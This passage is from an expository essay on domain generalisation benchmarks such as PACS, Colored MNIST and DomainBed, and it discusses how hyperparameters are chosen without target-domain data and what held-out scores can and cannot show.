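The choice of label mattered even when the images came from the same dataset. On a coloured version of dSprites, a set of simple shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour. They did not generalise perfectly to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Networks learn colour easily, and this bias helps only with the first task. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone. Their experiments cannot prove this for every possible method, but they support the fourth step of the argument, that the surviving predictors cannot be ranked using source data.

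Later researchers still distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which evaluates a family of additive models on unfamiliar data, uses this distinction and credits it to the OoDBench+ framework.

### What people know about sketches

A preference for shape is much better founded than a random seed, so it may seem unfair to treat these biases as guesses. People can recognise a sketched horse without first studying thousands of labelled sketches, and Li and colleagues wanted PACS to encourage "a more human-like model" for which a dog is a dog in any medium. There is also good reason to expect shape to work on sketches, because people draw animals so that others will recognise them, and a line drawing contains little except shape.

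But this reason comes from knowledge about drawing that the labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons do not contain. People have seen animals move, stand in poor light and disappear behind trees, and most have seen many drawings. A researcher who builds a preference for shape into a network adds some of this knowledge to the source data. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues note that early case counts in the epidemic cannot determine the infectious period, so epidemiologists narrow it down with data on how the virus behaves in patients.

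People also know when shape is a poor guide. They look at the outline of a pencil drawing and the colour of a tomato because they know what each kind of image preserves. PACS gives the learner no description of what the target images preserve. A preference for shape that works on its sketches may fail on tissue slides, where everyday experience is little help in judging which differences matter.

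## Choosing a model without data from the target domain

A researcher has to decide how strongly to apply a bias such as style transfer, or how heavily to penalise unequal risks. These settings, like the learning rate and the length of training, are called hyperparameters because they are fixed outside the process that adjusts the network's weights. In ordinary supervised learning, the researcher trains a network with each of several settings and keeps the one that does best on a validation set of labelled examples held out from training. This works because the validation and test examples come from the same distribution. In domain generalisation, the researcher has no validation set that matches the target domain, because the learner must not use any examples from it.

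### Selection as a learning problem

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem, which researchers had wrongly treated as a question of experimental design. They consider it at least as hard as fitting the network, since any model parameter could be relabelled as a hyperparameter. Like other learning problems, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

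V-REx penalises unequal risks across domains. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, it switches from the colour rule to the digit rule once the penalty weight β exceeds 80, so choosing β amounts to choosing the classifier. A researcher who chooses β by accuracy on held-out source images will select a value below 80, because the colour rule scores 85 per cent on those images and the digit rule 75 per cent. The researcher therefore ends up with the colour rule, as they would without the penalty.

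Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters. Many earlier papers did not say, so their authors may have used the test data. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) names three earlier papers whose authors, it says, tuned hyperparameters after looking at the unseen domain. Confusingly, it calls their procedure "leave-one-domain-out validation", almost the same name that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use for a procedure that holds out only source domains.

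### Three ways to select

Take PACS with sketches as the target, and suppose that a researcher has 20 candidate settings.

Pooled source validation is the simplest procedure. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, trains one network per setting on the rest, and keeps the network with the highest accuracy on the combined validation images. This assumes that source and target have similar distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a classical error bound in support, but that bound, like Zheng's, includes the distance between source and target, so it gives little information about accuracy on sketches.

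Leave-one-domain-out selection imitates the test on the target domain. If the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, the researcher trains three networks for each setting, each on a different pair of sources, and tests each network on the remaining source. The researcher then picks the setting with the highest average accuracy and uses it to train a final network on all three sources. This method assumes that the source and target domains come from the same meta-distribution and that the goal is good average performance over it.

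Oracle selection uses a validation set of labelled sketches from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it to study methods that lack a selection procedure, but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They recommend limiting access to the target data, since unlimited access would allow training on it. In their experiments, each algorithm may query the validation set 20 times, once per hyperparameter setting, and may not use the target data to decide when to stop training.

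Leave-one-domain-out selection seems the best match for the task, but with three sources, each trial network learns from two domains while the final network learns from three. The researcher therefore tunes the settings for a different problem. The trial networks also have less data, by an amount that depends on which domain is held out. Of the 6,062 photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS, 4,392 remain without the photographs and only 3,718 without the cartoons. Methods that compare domains also have fewer constraints to work with. In the earlier example with ten spurious features, two sources give only one equation instead of the two available from three sources.

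A small estimation problem shows why the best setting can depend on the number of domains. Suppose each domain's score is a common value plus its own deviation. The common value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the deviations have variance 3. The best prediction for a new domain is the average score of the n observed domains multiplied by n/(n + 3). This multiplier is 0.4 for two domains and 0.5 for three, so tuning it on two and applying it to three gives the wrong value, even with perfect measurements. For eight and nine domains, the multipliers are 0.73 and 0.75, so the error hardly matters.

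The average that decides the winner is also based on only three held-out domains, which is little evidence for choosing among 20 settings.

### ERM against eight other algorithms

The first version of the DomainBed study, from July 2020, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets with all three selection procedures. (The later version, published at ICLR, has more algorithms and different figures.) For each algorithm and target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 hyperparameter settings at random. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and divisions of the data, so that their error bars would include luck in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

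Besides ERM, IRM and three feature-matching methods (CORAL, MMD and DANN), the study includes C-DANN, which matches features class by class, and a form of Mixup that blends images from different domains. Group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) weights domains with larger errors more heavily. Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) splits the training domains during training so that the network learns to generalise from some to others. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns are averages over all seven datasets.

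| Algorithm | PACS, pooled | PACS, leave-one-out | PACS, oracle | All, pooled | All, leave-one-out | All, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DRO | 84.1 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 84.3 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 84.8 | 82.4 | 86.8 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
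| MMD | 85.0 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 82.8 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection procedure. Their table narrowly confirms this, since MMD leads ERM by 0.9 points under leave-one-domain-out selection. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a two-class task on which MMD scored 42.6 per cent and ERM 34.2, both worse than random guessing. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged about a third of a point higher than MMD.

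*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also reports that ERM beat the best published averages it found on four datasets. ERM scored 85.7 per cent on PACS, against 84.5, and led by between 0.8 and 2 points on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and Office-Home. The paper attributes this mainly to a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation and careful tuning. It adds that the earlier methods might improve with the same techniques, so the result does not refute them. This version of ERM also made assumptions about the target, since the augmentation included random colour changes and turned a tenth of the images grey.

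On PACS, CORAL ranked first under pooled validation, DANN under leave-one-domain-out selection and DRO under oracle selection. DRO ranked eighth of nine under pooled validation. The three winners beat ERM by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points, margins too small to distinguish from chance with three repetitions. Changing the selection procedure moved ERM's score by up to 3.8 points, more than the gap between the best and worst algorithms under any single procedure.

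Pooled validation outperformed leave-one-domain-out selection for all nine algorithms on PACS. Across all seven datasets, ERM's average was 3.2 points higher with pooled validation, but the difference shrinks to 0.8 without Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that this does not make pooled validation the right procedure, since oracle selection beat it by about two points on average.

### Why source data could not find the good setting

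Choosing a model without target data can greatly reduce accuracy. On Colored MNIST, IRM, which looks for features with the same best classifier in every source domain, averaged 70.2 per cent under oracle selection, but 51.8 under pooled validation and 36.3 under leave-one-domain-out selection.

| Target domain | ERM, pooled | ERM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, pooled | IRM, leave-one-out | IRM, oracle |
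|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% of the time | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| Colour right 80% of the time | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 49.5 | 72.8 |
| Colour right 10% of the time | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |

When colour is right 10 per cent of the time in the target, one of the 20 settings for IRM reached 65.2 per cent accuracy, not far below the 75 per cent achievable from the digit alone. Pooled validation selected another of the same 20 networks, which scored 10.1 per cent. This method was bound to favour networks that use colour, because a network that ignored colour would have scored ten points lower on the source images.

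Leave-one-domain-out selection fails here for the same reason. A network trained on the first source, where colour predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, can score 80 per cent on the second by following colour, and one trained on the second can score 90 per cent on the first. The average is again 85 per cent, against 75 for the digit rule. Each trial network also has only one training domain, so IRM has no other domain to compare it with, and the best classifier for that domain automatically satisfies IRM's constraint.

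The first two rows of the table show a different failure. If the target is the domain where colour predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, the sources are those where it does so 80 and 10 per cent of the time. Pooling the sources makes colour nearly useless, so networks learn the digit and pooled validation works well. But a trial network that follows colour in one source is wrong most of the time on the other, and accuracy averages 15 per cent over the two trials. A setting under which the network learns nothing would score about 50 per cent and be selected. This probably explains why the final networks scored between 46 and 50 per cent, close to chance.

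Adding one source domain could change which rule pooled validation selects. Suppose that the reversed domain remains the target and colour is right 70 per cent of the time in a third source. Colour's average accuracy across the pooled sources is then 80 per cent, so validation still selects it over the digit. If colour is instead right 20 per cent of the time in the third source, its average falls to 63 per cent and validation selects the digit rule. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes experiments with these two kinds of addition. With the 70 per cent domain, accuracy on the worst domain remained far below the median. The gap was much smaller when the added domain was one in which colour usually indicates the wrong label.

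The source data could therefore have been used to identify the good setting if they had included an example of the reversal. Without one, pooled validation would even be the right choice for some targets, such as one where colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time.

### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

The strongest reply to the argument from Colored MNIST is that on real datasets, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually more accurate on a shifted one too. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They compared each model's accuracy on new data from its training distribution with its accuracy on a shifted distribution. For many pairs of datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a line when one accuracy was plotted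 against the other.

The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, for example, and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation and a and b depend on the pair of datasets. If a is 1 and b is −1, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on the source has 61 per cent on the target, and one with 95 per cent has 74. Both lose a great deal, but the better model on the source is also the better one on the target. As long as a is positive and models lie close to the line, pooled validation picks a good model for the target without any data from it.

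| Training data | Shifted data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | new cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 |

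R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation, optimiser settings, training time and the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, these changes moved models along the line but not away from it. This is the most relevant result for choosing hyperparameters, because it implies that whatever improves source accuracy also improves target accuracy.

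The relation has been observed empirically, but no theorem guarantees it. Under known error bounds, target accuracy can vary widely when two distributions are far apart, and Miller and colleagues found cases in which it does. On the tissue images in Camelyon-17, models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals scored between about 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent on a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it but did not remove it. The relation also did not hold for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, such as random noise.

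Source and target accuracy can also be inversely related. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that a more diverse set of models reveals different patterns on some real datasets, sometimes including this inverse relation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that a spurious correlation can bend the line relating the two accuracies into a moon shape.

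*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a case in which longer training reversed the relation between source and target accuracy. On a version of Colored MNIST with noisy training labels, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy among networks that had fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The relation was positive when training stopped early or the labels had no noise. This complicates pooled validation, which is used to choose training time along with other hyperparameters.

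### Which case PACS resembles

Salaudeen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on PACS. They trained 2,804 networks with varied architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters, using sketches as the target domain. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 after the probit transformation, so PACS is much more like the datasets where the two are linearly related than like Colored MNIST.

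They then looked for groups of sketches on which the relation does not hold. They recorded whether each network classified each sketch correctly, then used an optimiser to choose a subset of a given size that minimised the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset. They measured the final correlation on networks not used to choose the subset, which guards against fitting the quirks of particular networks.

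On PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (below −0.3) between source and target accuracy had about 250 of the 3,929 sketches, or 6 per cent. The share was larger on the other benchmarks, at about 25 per cent on Terra Incognita, 30 per cent on VLCS and more than 70 per cent on a collection of chest X-rays. Sketches that most networks got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the negative subsets are not merely the hardest images. The optimiser also found a subset of 60 per cent of the PACS sketches on which source accuracy had no relation to target accuracy (a correlation of 0.01). Pooled validation would not help to choose a model if the target domain consisted of drawings like those.

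Even the correlation of 0.81 is weaker than it sounds, since its R² is about 0.66, compared with more than 0.99 for the re-created test sets of Miller and colleagues. It also covers networks of very different quality, some pretrained and some trained from scratch, whereas a researcher usually chooses among networks that are all fairly good. If the scatter around the line stayed the same, a group with a quarter of the spread in source accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.33.

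The DomainBed results are consistent with this. Oracle selection raised ERM's score on PACS by only 1.4 points over pooled validation, so selecting by source accuracy had found a network close to the best of the 20. But 1.4 points is several times the top algorithm's lead over ERM. Source accuracy is therefore good enough to avoid poor settings, but may not be reliable enough to decide between methods. The evidence from Salaudeen and colleagues does not cover the other three PACS targets, which could behave differently.

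Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can reliably test whether a model depends on spurious features only if source and target accuracy are not strongly and positively correlated. On Colored MNIST, for example, relying on colour raises source accuracy but lowers target accuracy. Special methods may help on benchmarks with this conflict, but choosing a model by source accuracy then favours the wrong ones. On benchmarks without it, removing spurious features brings little benefit, and ERM does well. By this argument, ERM's parity with special methods on PACS may reflect the shift from photographs to sketches more than the merits of invariance.

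On PACS, source accuracy ranks the surviving predictors roughly, and better than chance, so it is too strong to say that source data cannot rank them. But researchers learned this by testing thousands of networks on labelled sketches. In Camelyon-17, a source accuracy of 95 per cent gave no indication that the relation between source and target accuracy would fail at the new hospital, and discovering the failure required labelled images from there. Expecting the relation to hold for a new target is therefore another assumption about how the target relates to the sources.

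### Selection procedures proposed since

Several researchers have tried to improve on pooled validation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compares it with selection on a domain held out of training, which represents limited information from somewhere closer to the target. With hospital data, a researcher may know which hospital is most like the target hospital. On PACS, holding out a domain would permanently reduce the training domains from three to two, and nobody has said whether paintings or cartoons should stand in for sketches. Krueger and colleagues suggest tuning on all the domains of a different dataset, which works only if the two datasets pose similar problems.

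*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) scores each model on both its classification error and the discrepancy between domains, on the grounds that lowering one can raise the other. The paper describes its results as initial. How well the score works depends on how discrepancy is measured. In Colored MNIST, about half the images in every domain are red and half green, so a measure that compared only the overall distribution of features would show no discrepancy in colour. A model that classifies by colour would then still be chosen, because its error on the source domains is lower. Comparing the colours within each class could reveal the difference between the two sources.

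*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) is the most thorough test of selection procedures. It began with PACS and a set of product reviews, comparing pooled validation with a score that gives equal weight to a setting's average and minimum accuracy on held-out source domains. Each search tried 100 settings and was repeated ten times. When an optimiser searched for the best score, mean accuracy over the classes on PACS was 73.5 per cent for pooled validation and 73.4 per cent for the new score, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −1.0 to +0.8 points. On the reviews, the new score was worse by 0.34 points. It also required three trial networks per setting instead of one.

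A second experiment separated the design of a selection procedure from its test. Zaveri trained networks with 64 settings for each target in VLCS and Office-Home and measured how well several source scores predicted target accuracy. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 when a score ranks all the settings in order of target accuracy. Regret is the difference in target accuracy between the best of the 64 settings and the chosen one, in percentage points, averaged over both datasets.

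| Source score | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, Office-Home | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.2 |

Holding out source domains predicted the ranking of settings slightly better on Office-Home and much worse on VLCS. Even a high correlation did not guarantee a good choice, because a score can rank the poor settings correctly and still misrank the best few. Pooled validation did well in absolute terms, with a regret of 0.9, whereas the median setting was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best.

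From these results, Zaveri devised a two-stage procedure. It keeps the 16 settings with the highest pooled accuracy, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation, a score that rewards consistency across domains. Zaveri fixed the procedure before testing it on two datasets not used in its design, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which has ten domains. It did 0.4 points better than pooled validation on Terra Incognita and 0.3 points worse on SVIRO. The average gain, with the datasets weighted equally, was 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.0. The chosen setting had a better consistency score than pooled validation's choice in all 14 target domains, but it was more accurate on the target in only five.

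The intervals include both a modest gain and a modest loss, so the experiments do not show that the procedures are equivalent. They also cover only one pretrained network, with most of its layers fixed and only 200 training steps. On Terra Incognita, retraining the same setting with a different seed typically changed target accuracy by about two points, many times the average gain being tested. Tuning with two sources for a model that will be trained on three cannot fully explain the results, because the new procedure also did worse on SVIRO, where tuning uses eight of the nine sources.

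Zaveri also tried choosing between selection procedures by their past results, applying to each of the four image datasets the procedure that had done best on the other three. This lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average compared with always using pooled validation, and by 1.9 points on VLCS. A researcher who adopts a selection procedure because it worked on earlier benchmarks also relies on those benchmarks' labelled target data, and has to assume that the next target will resemble them.

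## What a score on the held-out domain does and does not show

The last step of the argument is that only data from the target can show which predictor is best, so a method can only be judged on the held-out domain. This could mean that a method's success depends on the target, so no ranking of methods holds for every target. It could also mean that no measurement on the source domains can show that a method will succeed on a new target without an assumption about how the target relates to them. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. If one method were best on every target, a researcher with only source data might still be unable to tell which method it was.

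### Does the ranking depend on the target?

If any distribution can be a target, the ranking depends on which one is chosen. On Colored MNIST, the digit rule scores higher when colour is right 10 per cent of the time, and the colour rule scores higher when it is right 85 per cent of the time. It is less obvious that rankings also change between the targets people care about. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for each PACS domain seem at first to settle this. The table compares ERM with DRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

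| Target | ERM, pooled validation (%) | DRO, pooled validation (%) | ERM, oracle (%) | DRO, oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 88.1 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Cartoon | 77.9 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Photo | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Sketch | 79.1 | 72.1 | 80.4 | 80.6 |

Under pooled validation, DRO had the highest score of nine algorithms on photographs and tied for the highest on cartoons, but only one algorithm did worse on sketches. Its leads over ERM could be due to chance, but it trails ERM by 7 points on sketches, about six times the standard error. This deficit disappears when labelled sketches are used to choose the hyperparameters, so DRO can handle sketches about as well as ERM, but validation on source data selected the wrong settings. A held-out score therefore measures a method together with its selection procedure, and either may cause a change of ranking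 between targets.

A ranking can also hold across a limited family of targets, if one method beats another on every domain in it. Whether any two methods meet this condition is an empirical question, and some pairs compared below come close.

### Can source data certify a method?

Colored MNIST also shows that source data alone cannot certify performance on a target domain, since the source data are the same for both targets. Source accuracy is a good guide only under an added assumption, for example that target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy.

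A held-out score shows how well a method did on the domain tested. Suppose a method does well on sketches and someone wants to use it on engravings. Sketches are now one more domain with labelled data, and engravings are the target. The sketch score doesn't show that the method will work on engravings without an assumption about how the two are related. Anyone who cites the score as evidence that the method generalises to new domains relies on the same kind of assumption, which the benchmark leaves out.

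Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that "only time can tell" whether an algorithm assumes the right invariance, comparing this to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody can prove but which had long resisted refutation. On this view, each new target domain is an attempt to refute a method's assumption. Passing these tests is good evidence if there are many of them and the method's designers did not know the answers beforehand, but PACS has difficulty meeting either condition.

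### What an average over four domains can carry

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also give scores by domain for ERM and for the earlier method with the best published PACS average. Nader Asadi and colleagues designed that method in 2019 to make networks rely on shape instead of texture.

| Target | ERM (%) | Shape-biased method (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 88.1 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
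| Cartoon | 78.0 | 79.4 | −1.4 |
| Photo | 97.8 | 96.8 | 1.0 |
| Sketch | 79.1 | 78.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 85.75 | 84.45 | 1.3 |

ERM did better on these four domains by an average of 1.3 points. Estimating which system would do better on new domains of a similar kind means treating the four differences as a sample. Their standard deviation is 2.7, so the standard error of the mean is 2.7/√4, or about 1.4, which is larger than the mean. The 95 per cent interval runs from −3.1 to 5.7 points. With the same mean and spread, it would take about 20 domains for the interval to exclude zero.

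Nearly all of the lead comes from art paintings. Without them, the mean difference is 0.03 points. ERM's lead over MetaReg, an earlier method with a published average of 83.6 per cent, also comes from one domain. The differences are 0.9, −1.2, 0.2 and 8.8 points, in the order of the table. Their mean is 2.2, but without sketches it is −0.03. Either lead could therefore have vanished if the designers of PACS had chosen only three of these four styles.

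Published error bars do not reflect the uncertainty about performance on a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a standard error of 0.5 points for ERM's PACS average, but every repetition of their study uses the same four domains. A thousand repetitions would bring this error close to zero without reducing the uncertainty about a fifth domain.

The figure of 1.4 points is only a rough guide, because the usual formula assumes four independent results. Any two of the four runs share two of their three training domains, and each domain is the target once and training data three times. An oddity in the cartoons, such as a class drawn unusually, can therefore affect all four scores. The formula also assumes that the domains were drawn at random from a population of domains, and those in PACS were not.

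Even a clear difference would not show that ERM is the better training objective, because the two systems in the table also differ in network, augmentation and tuning.

### Published scores that do not match

Experimental setups often differ between PACS papers. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, complain of "inconsistent or unfair comparisons". Of three groups they describe, one held back ten per cent of the training data for validation but did not follow the official split, and the other two used no validation set. Only two of the three used data augmentation. Because the dataset is small and the target is far from the sources, results also depend on the learning rate, its schedule and the optimiser. Piratla and colleagues conclude that comparisons between implementations are useless, and moved their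 own PACS results to an appendix with a warning.

The AlexNet baselines of Li and colleagues and of Cappio Borlino and colleagues differ by 4.75 points, more than twice the 2.16-point lead that Li and colleagues reported for their own method over ERM. In the list of published PACS results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compiled, nine methods have averages between 69.2 and 71.2 per cent, all below the later AlexNet baseline of 71.80.

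The best published average rose by about 15 points between 2017 and 2019, from 69.21 to 84.46 per cent. Over roughly the same period, researchers moved from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then to ResNet-50. ERM alone scores about 79 per cent with ResNet-18 and almost 86 with ResNet-50, so changing only the network and the training recipe could have produced a similar rise.

Piratla and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running everything in one existing implementation, with ResNet-18. Their method, common-specific decomposition (CSD), splits the last layer's weights into a part shared by all domains and a part specific to each, then discards the specific part after training. CSD averaged 80.69 per cent, against 79.05 for ERM. It differed from ERM by −0.3 points on photographs, 1.9 on art paintings, 0.2 on cartoons and 4.7 on sketches, so sketches account for almost three quarters of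 its lead. The standard error of the mean difference across domains is 1.1 points, which is again large relative to the mean of 1.6.

The main experiments with CSD use far more domains than PACS has. One uses handwritten samples of 111 Devanagari characters, with each writer as a domain. It trains on up to 76 writers, chooses settings with 10 others and tests on 20 more. With 76 training writers, CSD scored 87.3 per cent and ERM 85.5, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 over three runs. The lead is about as large as on PACS, but it is an average over 20 writers, all tested with the same model. The result is also easier to interpret, because a new writer is an obvious next case.

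### How a public target becomes a validation set

The labels of the PACS sketches have been public since 2017, so a researcher can try ten versions of a method, test each on sketches and publish the best. This is oracle selection, even if the researcher used only source data to choose each version's learning rate. The field as a whole can also use the target to select a method, without any one person breaking the rules, if twenty groups each test one method and only the methods that score well are published and imitated.

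Researchers hold out a domain because they cannot judge a method's generalisation from the source domains alone. Once they use scores on the held-out domain to decide which ideas to keep, it serves as a validation set, and they need another unseen domain to judge the result.

Selection can inflate scores in two ways, the first of which is luck. Suppose twenty methods are equally good and each published average has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the twenty averages will be about 0.9 points too high on average. Rerunning the top-scoring method with new seeds would remove this false lead.

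The other is adaptation to the particular target, which new seeds cannot reveal. Cappio Borlino and colleagues raised accuracy on sketches by almost 15 points with style transfer. Anyone who has read that result has a good reason to use style transfer on PACS, and the gain will recur however often they repeat the experiment. But the reason comes from labelled sketches, so the score no longer tests whether the designer could have chosen the right bias without them. It is also weak evidence of what the designer would achieve on an unfamiliar target.

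Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention limiting the number of queries to the target data, and also a technique from differential privacy in which whoever holds the test data adds random noise to each accuracy before reporting it, so that the same data can be reused many times. Neither measure can work across a whole field when everyone has the labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the target can also influence results less visibly, because even a researcher who selects hyperparameters with source data has to decide which values to search, and may have narrowed that range earlier by looking at the target.

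PACS rankings may still be informative after years of reuse. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had also been public for years when Miller and colleagues ran their experiments, and models ranked in almost the same order on re-created test sets as on the originals. However, a re-created test set contains new images from nearly the same distribution, so it can reveal overfitting to particular images but not to a domain. A comparable check for PACS would need styles that nobody used when designing the methods.

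### Testing each model on several targets

Zhang and colleagues built the NICO++ dataset partly to escape the limits of holding out one domain. They regard testing on one domain at a time as a compromise forced by datasets with few domains, because a model in use may encounter many kinds of data. NICO++ has about 232,000 photographs in 80 classes, and its domains are contexts such as grass, water, autumn or dim light, ten of which are common to all classes. In their standard test, they train a model on four of the six domains that were publicly available and test it on the other two. They do this three times, so that each domain is held out once.

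They also explain why the spread of the four PACS scores is a poor measure of whether a model is equally reliable across domains. Each score comes from a different model with different training data, so a low score on sketches may be due to the difficulty of sketches or to their absence from training. Testing one model on several target domains gives a spread that describes that model. Their own standard test only partly achieves this, because the 4.4-point spread they report for ERM covers all six domains and so combines results from three models with different training sets.

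A second advantage of NICO++ is lower random variation. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and measured how much its accuracy on the target varied between seeds and over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data). They also measured how much accuracy rose when they chose the model using target data instead of source data. These are the figures for ERM, in percentage points.

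| Benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard deviation between epochs | Gain from selecting with target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.82 | 0.96 | 2.66 |
| VLCS | 0.58 | 0.83 | 3.59 |
| Office-Home | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| DomainNet | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| NICO++ | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

If two methods each have three runs and a standard deviation of 0.82 points across seeds, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A lead of less than about 1.3 points on PACS could easily be luck. On NICO++ the threshold is about 0.2 points. These thresholds are rough because three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower variation on NICO++ to closer agreement between its domains' labelling rules. Its larger test sets, which consist entirely of photographs, may also have contributed.

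Yu and colleagues tested whether oracle selection helps less when there are more target domains. They divided the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped them. They did the same with NICO++, which several of them helped create. In each case, they chose hyperparameters either with source validation data or by the highest accuracy on one, two or three targets together. The table shows how many points oracle selection added to the average accuracy.

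| Target domains | Selected for one target | Selected for two targets | Selected for three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The direction of this result was certain in advance, because a single setting for all targets cannot average higher than the best setting for each. Suppose that one setting scores 80 per cent on the first target and 70 on the second, while another scores 75 and 76. Choosing separately for each target gives an average of 78, while a single choice for both gives at most 75.5. Only the size of the reduction is informative. With three targets, it ranged from 35 to 79 per cent, and more than half of the benefit remained in the first and third rows.

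The experiment covers one team choosing among hyperparameters, so it does not measure the effect of years of choosing among methods. The same reasoning applies to methods, however, because an idea is less likely to suit three targets by chance than to suit one. Yu and colleagues recommend evaluating every trained model on multiple domains. They kept the old protocol for PACS because holding out two of its four domains would leave only two for training.

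### Gains over ERM that others have reproduced

On NICO++, Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with 19 other methods. Fourteen had a higher average than ERM's 77.4 per cent, all by less than two points. The best was Ensemble of Averages (EoA), which combines several networks whose weights are averages over many training steps, at 79.2 per cent. The scores vary little between seeds, so EoA's lead over ERM is probably real. It is still small compared with the remaining gap to a model trained on data from the target distribution, which scored 89.3 per cent.

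Yu and colleagues reran ten methods under their revised protocol, with new pretrained networks. For each method and target, they tried ten random settings, used validation data from the source domains to choose one, and trained it with two more seeds. The table gives each method's lead over ERM in percentage points. The "earlier" columns hold results they collected mostly from other publications. The other columns come from their own runs with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a different type of network.

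| Method | PACS, earlier | PACS, ResNet-50 | PACS, ViT | Five datasets, earlier | Five datasets, ResNet-50 | Five datasets, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| CORAL | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
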